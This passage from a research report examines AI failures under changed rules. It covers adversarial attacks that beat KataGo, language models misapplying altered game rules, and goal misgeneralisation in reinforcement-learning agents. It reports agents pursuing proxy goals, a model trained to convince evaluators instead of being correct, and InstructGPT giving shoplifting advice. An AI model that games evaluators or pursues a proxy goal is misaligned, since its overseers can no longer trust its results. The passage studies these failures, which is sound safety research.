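None of these wins depends on how dead stones are treated, because the adversary captures KataGo's ring before the game ends, and the captured stones would come off the board under any rules. The researchers also checked that the adversary was not winning any of these games by the passing trick. In two games against Leela Zero listed in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won by 354.5 and 367.5 points. With a komi of 6.5, those are the margins for owning all 361 points of the board as Black and as White, respectively.

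The attack also works on programs the adversary never trained against, though much less often. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates probably understate how vulnerable the programs are, because the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo.

People can do better than the adversary against an unfamiliar program. Pelrine studied the adversary's games, learned the method and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and also won after giving it nine handicap stones. With that head start, a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, SAI and FineArt in the same way.

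To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside KataGo's network in pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few features differed strongly at layer 26. The same features also changed in a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. This shows where the network treats complete and broken rings differently, but not what it calculates there or why the answer is wrong.

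### Attempts to repair KataGo

In the Reddit thread, Wu had asked whether extra training on the passing positions would make the network robust or only force the adversary to adapt slightly. The cyclic attack soon provided a test. Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started about 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack is under way.

This worked against the adversary it was meant to stop. By May 2023, a new KataGo network with only 32 visits per move had won all 50 of its games against that adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, using about half as much computing as its original training. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way. Each percentage point of win rate took more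 computing than before, so the researchers think it possible that training KataGo much more in this way would make the attack require too much computing to be practical.

A year of such training had not solved the problem by December 2023. When the researchers attacked KataGo's strongest network from that month, they found another variant of the cyclic attack and a new attack, which *Adversarial policies in Go* calls the gift attack. The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits. The adversary sets up a sequence in which one player gives up two stones and takes back one, and KataGo gives away the two stones for no apparent reason.

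Tseng, McLean, Pelrine, Wang and Gleave tested broader defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). As *Adversarial policies in Go* describes, they examined KataGo's training on hand-made positions, trained it in repeated rounds against increasingly strong adversaries, and replaced the usual network with a vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

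The passing mistake was easier to repair because a programmer can write a short rule for when KataGo may pass, though even that rule mishandles sekis. To judge whether a ring of stones is in danger, a program has to work out how the surrounding fights will end, a judgement KataGo's developers trained the network to make.

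## Changed rules in other games and in language models

The Go cases change the scoring but keep the board and nearly all the legal moves the same. In other games, researchers have tried bigger changes, including new starting positions, new moves and a reversed winning condition. After such a change, a trained network can still make legal moves but play badly, because good play under the new rules may be completely different from good play under the old ones.

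Results also depend on how much help the system gets. Researchers may retrain it under the new rules, describe the rules to it in words, or do neither. Even if they do neither, a program with search gets some help, because its search can run the new game's code even though its network has trained only on the old game.

### New starting positions

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, with a few restrictions. The pieces move as usual and the goal is still checkmate, so a player can't rely on memorised openings but can still use most other knowledge of chess.

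In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to copy the chess engine Stockfish. The training data was about 525 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's move. The network does not search, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move. The researchers then had it play two variants without retraining it or giving it any sign that the game had changed. It played on the chess server Lichess and in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish.

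| Game | What changes | Legal moves | Lichess rating | Share of players rated lower | Tournament place (of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chess | nothing | 99.92% | 1550 ± 45 | 48.5% | 3rd |
| Chess960 | starting position | 99.36% | 1571 ± 51 | 42.9% | 5th |
| Horde | White's army and Black's goal | 95.96% | 1178 ± 68 | 8.4% | 6th |

On Lichess, the network was about as strong at Chess960 as at ordinary chess, but it did clearly worse in the tournament. The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so Chess960 weakens both sides, while Stockfish searches for the best move from any position. If so, the tournament better measures how much strength the network lost. The researchers also could not control who played the network on Lichess.

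The network usually made legal moves even in positions that no real game would produce. In one test, the researchers filled boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks. The network made a legal move in 90.2% of these positions, but it chose the move Stockfish rated best in only 2.0%, compared with 56.3% in ordinary test positions. A knight moves the same way however many there are, so what the network has learned about each piece still applies. But the best move depends on how all the pieces work together, and nothing in the training positions showed how to play boards like these.

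### New moves and new pieces

A habit that works under one set of rules can be a mistake when the pieces move differently. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a version of chess in which pawns can advance only one square at a time. Black moves a knight to a square that would look bad in ordinary chess, because a white pawn could advance two squares and attack two knights at once. In this version the pawn can't reach that position in one move, so the knight is safe. A network trained on ordinary chess might still avoid the square, even though the reason for avoiding it no longer applies.

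The study did not test whether a network would make that mistake. The researchers trained AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, shogi and Go, from scratch for ordinary chess and for each of nine variants. They used the same settings and a million training steps every time. Most of the variants change castling or pawn moves, but one counts stalemate as a win instead of a draw.

When AlphaZero played itself with a minute per move, White scored 50.8% in ordinary chess, 51.1% when stalemate counted as a win, and 54.0% in "torpedo" chess, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere. These scores describe the balance of each variant, not the program's strength. Tomašev and colleagues had no other strong players of the variants to compare it with, and relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author. The study is good evidence that one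 training method can cope with many rule sets when developers retrain the system for each, but it provides no evidence about whether skill carries over from one to another.

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They used Ludii, a collection of over 500 board games in a common format, and trained a separate network by self-play for 20 hours on each game or variant. They then had a network play a game it had not trained on against the network trained on that game. Both sides searched with 800 simulations per move, and each match lasted 300 games. The search used the new game's code, so it considered only legal moves and scored finished games correctly, but the networks had no input describing the rule change.

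The most striking success came from Minishogi, a 5×5 version of shogi (Japanese chess) with fewer types of piece. Without retraining, the Minishogi network won 97% of its games at full-sized shogi against the network trained on shogi. That opponent was probably weak, since a network trained on Hasami Shogi, a very different game in which each player has only one type of piece, scored 52.7% against it. The shogi network won none of its games at Minishogi.

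The results for board size have a similar explanation. In Hex, a connection game described below, a network trained on an 11×11 board won every game on the 13×13 board, while the 13×13 network won none on the 11×11 board. Games on larger boards take longer to play and compute, so a network trained on a large board gets less practice in the same 20 hours. A high score against the native network may therefore reflect better general training more than successful adaptation.

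A score near 50% can also mislead, because draws can hide a difference in skill. In Broken Line, players try to make a diagonal line of a given length. A network trained to make lines of five scored 49.7% when six were needed, but most of those games were probably draws. Some percentages in the paper are possible only if a draw counts as half a win, and the scores between these two versions stayed within a fraction of a point of 50% even after retraining.

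### A reversed winning condition

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their two opposite sides, and exactly one player can succeed. In Misère Hex, the player who makes the connection loses. The board and the moves stay the same, but the winner of every finished position changes. By comparison, a one-point error in komi changes the winner in less than 1% of Go games.

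Soemers and colleagues had ordinary Hex networks trained on five board sizes play Misère Hex on an 11×11 board, and none won a game. The network trained on Misère Hex also won no games of ordinary Hex on any of the five boards. The search had the right winning condition each time, but an 11×11 board has 121 cells, so for most of the game it relied on a value network that favoured the wrong side's connection.

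The 19×19 network also won no games of ordinary Hex at 11×11, where the goal was the same as in training, so scores of 0% don't prove that the networks were playing toward the old goal to the end. Apart from any general weakness, though, a value network trained on ordinary Hex systematically steers the search toward losing positions in Misère Hex.

Reversing the network's value output would not solve this. An estimate that Black has a 70% chance of connecting, for example, is based on both players wanting to connect. If both are trying not to, Black's chance of being forced to connect might be anything. Reversing the result is correct only on a finished board. Pascutto raised the same problem about rescoring old Go games for a new komi.

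The researchers then trained each Hex network for another 20 hours on Misère Hex. In a second version, they first reset the final layers, hoping to reduce the bias towards the old game's moves. The table shows win rates against a network trained only on Misère Hex.

| Board used for ordinary Hex training | No retraining | 20 hours of Misère Hex | 20 hours, with final layers reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
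| 7×7 | 0% | 56.7% | 87.3% |
| 9×9 | 0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| 11×11 | 0% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| 13×13 | 0% | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

The 11×11 network went from losing every game to winning nearly all of them. Its knowledge of connections and blocking was evidently useful for the opposite goal once further training had changed how the network used it. Most of this knowledge seems to have been in the earlier layers, since resetting the last ones did little harm. However, the retrained networks had 40 hours of training in total and their opponent had 20, so the comparison favours them and does not show that time spent on ordinary Hex is as useful as the same time spent on Misère Hex.

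Earlier training can also do lasting harm. The 19×19 network still lost almost every game after 20 hours of Misère training. When the same network instead trained for 20 hours on ordinary Hex at 11×11, it won 44.7% of its games, so it adapted to the smaller board much better when the goal stayed the same. Each network comes from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

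Some transfers from Diagonal Hex, a variant in which only diagonal connections count, also failed. A network trained on 13×13 Diagonal Hex still won none of its games after 20 hours of retraining on ordinary Hex on the same size of board. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the different rules for connecting, or the different results the value network had learned to predict, since ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in ordinary Hex. However, the network trained on 7×7 Diagonal Hex won 99.3% of its 13×13 Hex games after retraining.

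Horde, the third game in the chess experiment, changes the goal for only one player. White has 36 pawns and no king, and still wins by checkmating Black. Black has the usual pieces and wins by capturing all of White's. Mészáros and colleagues argue that their network plays better as Black, with the new goal, than as White, with the usual goal and 36 pawns.

The results do not support this well. The network won 31 of 250 games as White, and the paper's table of results implies that it did slightly better as Black, with 45 wins in 250 games. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours. Black is also the easier side, and won 61% of the games that the chess engines in the tournament played against each other. Capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too, so the network could make progress towards Black's new goal by playing as it had learned to in ordinary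 chess.

A rule about winning can matter even if it applies in only some games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) tests a planner on a small board game with a limit on its length. If the players reach the limit, a tiebreak based on the remaining pieces decides the winner. Random players almost never get that far, but the tiebreak decides about half of the games between competent players. The researchers gave the planner a model of the game that omitted the tiebreak. This model predicted at least 98% of positions correctly and passed its accuracy check, yet the planner lost to the baseline. As with DeepZenGo's komi, tests on ordinary examples did little to reveal the problem.

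### Telling a language model the new rule

Researchers can describe a new rule to a language model in plain words, which is impossible with a chess or Hex network. But the model's training text contains far more examples of the usual rule than of the new one, and those examples can affect its answers even when it appears to understand the instruction.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues, a different group from the developers of CGI, reported the best-known early test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They gave four language models 11 familiar tasks, first under the usual rules and then under altered ones. The prompt stated the altered rule, and the models got no extra training. The researchers also asked an easier question to check that each model had understood the change. For addition in base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4, the strongest of the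 four, when prompted to reason step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule accuracy | Understanding check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two-digit numbers | base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a program's result | list positions count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
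| Completing a set in the card game SET | one condition inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

In the chess test, half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 could state where the knights and bishops began but was barely better than chance at judging whether four moves from there were legal. The chess transformer made legal moves in more than 99% of Chess960 positions without being told about the change. Its task was easier in one respect, because its input showed where every piece stood, whereas GPT-4 had to work out the position from the moves.

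GPT-4 did better when the altered rule was a common one. It was more accurate in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, although base 9 is closer to base 10. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models combined general reasoning with habits tied to the usual rule. However, an altered task may also be harder in itself. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, for example, though this difference seems too small to explain a drop of 60 percentage points.

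Those models date from early 2023. Later ones are much stronger, and fairly robust when only the description of a game changes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises familiar games such as tic-tac-toe by changing the symbols and leaving out the name, but keeps the rules. Each model played 100 games per version, with the rules in its prompt. The disguises mostly made little difference, and the models often recognised the game from its rules. Recognising the game helps here because the usual strategy still works, but it could have led the model to the wrong strategy if the goal had changed too.

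Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, changed the goal but kept the board the same. He gave 14 models images of final positions from tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes, and asked who had won or lost. The prompt stated either the usual rule or its reverse. In reversed tic-tac-toe, for example, a player who makes three in a row loses. There were two players and no draws, so guessing would again score 50%.

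On average, the models were right 67.1% of the time under the usual rule and 52.5% under the reversed one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model to improve, from 66.8% to 71.7%, so a bias towards the usual rule is common but not universal.

Some models did much worse than guessing. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, was right about Reversi 65.1% of the time under the usual rule and 22.2% under the reversed one. Each question has only two valid answers, so a model that could not read the board should score about 50% under both rules. The score of 22.2% suggests that the model usually gave the answer that was correct under the usual rule.

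Changing a few words removed most of the difference. In one version, Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless labels KAP and POM, for instance telling the model that the player with fewer pieces was KAP and asking which player was KAP.

| How the prompt asks | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner or loser | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Meaningless labels | 65.4% | 63.1% |
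| Same labels, defined as favourable or unfavourable | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| Winner or loser, reasoning step by step | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Meaningless labels, reasoning step by step | 84.8% | 84.1% |

The models applied the reversed condition almost as well as the usual one when the labels did not suggest success. Telling them that KAP was the favourable outcome brought back the gap between the two conditions, although it gave them no new information about the board. Step-by-step reasoning made all the answers more accurate, but when the prompt still used "winner" and "loser", it reduced the gap only from 14.6 to 10.9 percentage points.

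Alam also retrained two small Qwen models. Training on the usual rule raised their accuracy under that rule but lowered it under the reversed rule, and training on the reversed rule had the opposite effect. When he trained them on both rules in tic-tac-toe and Reversi, they improved under both rules in Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, which he had left out of training. As in KataGo's self-play, varying the rule rewards a model for playing by whichever rule applies.

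In these tests, the models judge finished games and never choose a move. A player of misère tic-tac-toe also has to work out how to force the opponent to complete a line, so a model could name the winner correctly and still play badly. The results also don't show how newer models would do, since GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 are no longer the strongest available.

### Games with no familiar version

Even in a completely new game, where no usual rule can interfere, clear instructions are not always enough. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) gave small language models the rules of a new strategy game in their prompts, without training them on it. When the models could write any move, many of their illegal moves broke a rule stated in the prompt. Between 43% and 75% of these, depending on the model, were attempts to train in an occupied city.

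When the researchers then restricted the models to legal moves, the models still usually lost to a player that chose legal moves at random. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters won 5 games, lost 37 and drew 8, while a Ministral model with 3 billion won 1, lost 47 and drew 2. They lost partly because they did little on each turn. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so their failure is weak evidence of what language models in general can do. But it does show that knowing which moves are legal is different from knowing which are good, as the boards full of knights did in chess.

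ARC-AGI-3, a test published by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, also leaves out the instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the player must work out how each game behaves and how to win. On each turn, a model receives one or more coloured grids of 64×64 cells, its progress through the levels and a list of available actions (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). In one game, the player has to discover by trial and error that small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles should match a reference colour and which should differ from it.

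The score depends on efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. For a game with L levels, it is

score = Σ l × min(1.15, (h/a)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L),

where the sum covers the completed levels, l is the number of a level, h is the number of actions in the human baseline for that level, and a is the number the model used. The score also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. Suppose that a game has five levels and a model completes the first three. If it matches the human baseline, it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions, it gets a quarter of that, or 10%. A low score can therefore mean that a model understood a game but took too long to do so.

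Reading the grids may be part of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces another test of discovering rules, also describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, which are separate from its main test and use short strings of characters instead of pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being given the rules. The researchers could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly and did not reproduce the human advantage in efficiency, so the text versions may also have been easier in other ways.

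A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules and goals from a limited number of attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the games as never seen before, and the foundation withholds 110 of the 135 games in the main sets from general release, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising solutions.

Working out the goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game is a different achievement from playing Misère Hex after learning ordinary Hex, because the model starts with no winning condition to abandon. Once it finds one, later levels build on it. For a closer comparison with the Go cases, researchers could let a model master one of these games and then reverse what completes a level without changing how the board looks. They could count how many more actions the model takes toward the old goal before it tries a new one.

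## Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

A program that loses after a rule change may be pursuing the wrong goal skilfully or playing badly. The Hex networks that lost every game of Misère Hex could have been doing either. The difference matters because a system that has lost its skill mostly achieves nothing, while a capable system with the wrong goal can do worse than one that acts at random.

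In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both a lost skill and a wrong goal in one agent. Other researchers had trained the agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every game, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A partner often showed the right order during training, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and kept incurring penalties, scoring far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent's inputs included these penalties, and nobody had ever rewarded it for following.

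### Two definitions

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation in terms of reward. It occurs when an agent trained to maximise a reward R gets little of that reward in a situation unlike those in training, because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′.

Their formal definition replaces "acts capably" with a comparison between two explanations of the agent's path. In the first, the agent is pursuing a goal, and the path's probability is averaged over a list of possible goals. In the second, the agent is a device that responds to whatever is in front of it according to a fixed table, and the probability is averaged over the possible tables. A policy misgeneralises if its reward is low and its path is more probable under the goal explanation than under the device explanation.

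Langosco and colleagues checked this on a 20×20 grid with paths they had scripted. A path to the goal's old location and a path to its new one each had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. A path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route had a probability of about 7%. The comparison can therefore detect that an agent is pursuing a goal, but only the reward shows whether it is the right one. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

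They also leave "low reward" without a formal definition, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. This matters for Go, where a komi error of one point hardly lowers a program's average reward. A program with that error would meet the definition only in a test made up of games decided by that point.

Shah and colleagues define a goal by what the system achieves. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if, without further tuning, it performs well at the task of achieving that goal in that setting. The system doesn't need an internal representation of the goal or any desire to reach it, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

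Shah and colleagues also require that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. They count it as able if developers could tune it to do so quickly compared with teaching it the task from scratch, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training. Otherwise, they call the failure one of capability, even if the behaviour looks purposeful.

If a Hex network is skilfully building connections in Misère Hex, it meets the definition that Langosco and colleagues use, but it may not meet the stricter one. The 11×11 network won nearly all its games after 20 hours of retraining, but 20 hours was also enough to train its opponent from scratch. The experiment therefore doesn't show that quick tuning would have worked.

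### The coin and the keys

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only points are the 10 for touching a coin, which also ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end beside a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

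An agent that cannot see the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this would happen, and their agent reached the coin slightly more often, so the coin may have had some influence. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so any influence was small.

The goals "run to the right" and "run to the wall" both explain this behaviour. To test which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "run to the right". They also prevented most of the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

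The keys-and-chests experiment tests a proxy that was imperfect from the start. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

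Langosco and colleagues suggest that "collect keys" was easier to learn because the agent could succeed at it more often than at "open chests". The agent still opened some chests, so it had not forgotten about them altogether. Its behaviour fits a mixture of the two goals better than either alone.

Later work has measured how much the training has to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt keys and chests and added two mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could score as high as possible on the proxy goal and still fall clearly short of the best score on the true goal. In their version of keys and chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most 3 chests in either kind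 of level, so a low score on the distinguishing levels does not come from a lack of rewards.

With ordinary training, the agent pursued the wrong goal in keys and chests until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the maze, the threshold was about the same when the cheese was usually in a corner, but only 1% when it was usually on a dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

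Language-model agents, which get their task from a prompt, can be distracted in a similar way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent collected a key, unlocked a door and reached its goal in every trial, but useless objects that looked like goals also influenced its route. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This failure is milder than the one in CoinRun, because an agent can take a detour and still complete its task.

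### Three places where things can go wrong

Shah and colleagues distinguish the goal the designers want, the goal they build into the training, and the goal that the system's behaviour reveals. These correspond to the intended, training and learned objectives in this report's first section. A gap between the intended and training objectives is misspecification, and one between the training and learned objectives is goal misgeneralisation. If the system no longer does anything well, that is a capability failure.

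| Failure | Score by the training objective | Score by the intended objective | Does another goal explain the behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspecification | high | low | yes, the training objective |
| Goal misgeneralisation | low | low | yes, a goal that worked in training |
| Capability failure | low | low | no |

The table suggests diagnosing a failure by first scoring the new behaviour with the old reward code. If it scores well, the training objective was wrong. If it scores badly, the next steps are to look for another goal that the system achieves well and to check whether a little tuning would let it achieve the intended one.

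The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates misspecification from misgeneralisation, and still uses the coin to illustrate misgeneralisation. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

One system can have more than one of these problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a case where developers specify the goal imperfectly and the system also generalises it badly. At other times the training records are too unclear to show which problem occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If the ratings had mostly rewarded informative answers to harmless questions, the model had wrongly extended the habit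 to harmful ones. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have rewarded this kind of answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

### Classifying the Go failures

DeepZenGo's komi error is mainly misspecification, because its value network judged positions by the komi of 7.5 that its developers had used in training.

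However, the wrong komi alone does not explain its losses to Mi and Park. It probably also lost through failures of skill, misjudging the score in the first game and misreading a group of stones in the second.

It is also unclear how to describe the training objective. Suppose the scoring code had a komi setting and the developers left it at 7.5. If the objective was "win at komi 7.5", the program did what its training rewarded. If it was "win at whatever komi is set", the program learned something narrower than the objective, which is goal misgeneralisation. CoinRun does not have this problem because its reward code specifies the coin, not the end of the level.

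Requiring the system to be able to achieve the intended goal helps only a little, because whether DeepZenGo was "able" to play with a komi of 6.5 may depend on whether one means the value network or the whole program. The network was difficult to correct, which suggests that it lacked the ability, but the team could still change the komi of the rollouts.

KataGo's early passes are harder to classify. They were not misspecification in the usual sense, because the resulting games were losses under the training objective too.

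There is a good case that KataGo lost a skill, or more exactly never fully acquired it. Its confidence when it passed was clearly mistaken under the rules in its input. It also failed to save surrounded rings of stones, which no sensible goal explains.

But these passes also make sense if the network was trying to win by the human count. Some of its training games used territory scoring, which usually gives the same result as that count, so it could have learned that goal. Its mistaken confidence does not rule this out, since an agent with the wrong goal can also expect a reward it won't get. And if the short search that mostly stops these passes counts as quick tuning, the program meets Shah and colleagues' requirement that it be able to achieve the intended goal.

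A researcher could help decide between these explanations by setting up boards on which the dead stones belong to KataGo, so that it wins by the mechanical count and loses by the human one. If the network consistently rated such positions as lost, "win by the human count" would be a good description of its goal. If its ratings were erratic, a gap in its knowledge would be more likely. At present, the blunders with rings of stones make a gap the better explanation, but they are only indirect evidence about passing.

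### Why training cannot settle the matter

Objectives that agree on every training game receive the same reward. Suppose a program takes komi as an input but trains only at komi 7.5. It might learn to win at 7.5, to win at the stated komi, or to hold more area than its opponent before komi is counted.

It then faces a test position at komi 6.5, where Black chooses among three moves. The table shows each move's chance of success under each objective.

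| Move | Black's final area lead | Win at 7.5 | Win at the stated komi (6.5) | Hold more area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 for certain | 0% | 0% | **100%** |
| B | 7 with probability 80%, otherwise −1 | 0% | **80%** | 80% |
| C | 9 with probability 60%, otherwise −3 | **60%** | 60% | 60% |

Each objective leads to a different move. At komi 7.5, however, "win at 7.5" and "win at the stated komi" would both lead to C. "Hold more area" would still lead to A and a loss, so training at 7.5 can correct a program that plays for area alone. That training cannot distinguish the other two objectives, because they give the same result in every training game.

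Several such positions with different odds would be more convincing than one, because random errors would not keep favouring the same objective.

When the rewards are the same, other features of the network and training method determine what it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler or offer more frequent success. In this example, ignoring the komi input is simpler than using it, since the input never changes. This is only a tendency, so it does not show which goal any particular network has learned.

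The same problem can arise when every training label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct. The system may instead learn to predict what a human engineer would say. That prediction differs from the right answer only on code that would fool the engineer, and training may never include any.

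Changing the reward does not help either if the training situations never separate the intended goal from the wrong one. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a maze agent with the cheese in or near one corner. They then asked GPT-4 to compare the agent's routes in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, built a new reward from its preferences, and retrained the agent in the original mazes. This helped for most sizes of the area in which the cheese could appear during training, but not when the cheese was always in the same place. The new reward could favour cheese over corners, but in those mazes every route to the cheese was also a route to the corner.

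A few training situations that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one are not always enough to teach the intended goal. In a small game that Shah and colleagues built, the agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it, and shields protect it. They trained one agent on games of 25 moves, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. In training it had earned points for apples and never for shields, but a strong preference for shields had done little harm there. Agents trained on games of 100 moves did not have this problem.

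Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and rewards are scaled so that an agent earns between 0 and 1 per level, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, an agent with entirely the wrong goal may pass, though the theorem does not show how likely this is.

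If a program's games resembled the human ones at komi 6.5, α for a one-point komi error would be only about 0.7%. Even a program trained at 6.5 might therefore end up playing for 7.5. The theorem covers single agents, not two-player games, but the arithmetic is the same.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible result and the agent's result. An adversary looks for the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, it keeps getting mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. The researchers prove that an agent which nearly minimises its worst-case regret comes close to the best possible score on the true goal, whatever mixture of levels it later meets.

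Their best method worked even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it relied on a program to calculate the best possible result for each level. When the method had to estimate this from the agent's own results, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. For DeepZenGo, that would have required the correct komi, which was missing from its training.

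### Do game programs have goals at all?

Some people object that game programs have only evaluations and habits, so it makes no sense to ask which goal they learned. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives several reasons. After training, a chess program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't protest its opponent's illegal moves, try to frustrate a human player, or look for more games to win. Training never rewarded these behaviors, so the poster sees no reason to expect them.

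A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replied that chess programs do pursue a goal, since they work coherently over many moves towards winning. The staff member added that these programs are safe because they can only output chess moves, so people could check every possible output.

The two disagree less than it first seems. The poster accepts that "trying to win" explains a chess program's choices among legal moves very well, but would call a system goal-oriented only if a simple description also covered its behaviour outside the game. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, so a program can have the goal of winning on the board and no goal outside it. Their definition is enough for asking whether a Go program is trying to win under a komi of 6.5 or 7.5 points.

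On this view, a goal is a short description that predicts behaviour. "It plays to win at komi 7.5" predicts a program's choices in thousands of close endgames that nobody has examined, while a list of its habits would have to cover each one separately. The description can also be wrong. If the program often gave up a 9-point lead as Black for no benefit, people would have to qualify or drop it.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how compact such a description can be. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object and the others on two in succession. The researchers then put pairs of objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so their choices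 could have been erratic.

For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and assumed that the agent would prefer A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

The 24 objects made 276 pairs. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest, where guessing would get about half right. So one score per object summarised most of an agent's choices. Preferences also depended on earlier training. An agent that had first learned to look for one object still valued that object's features after training on another.

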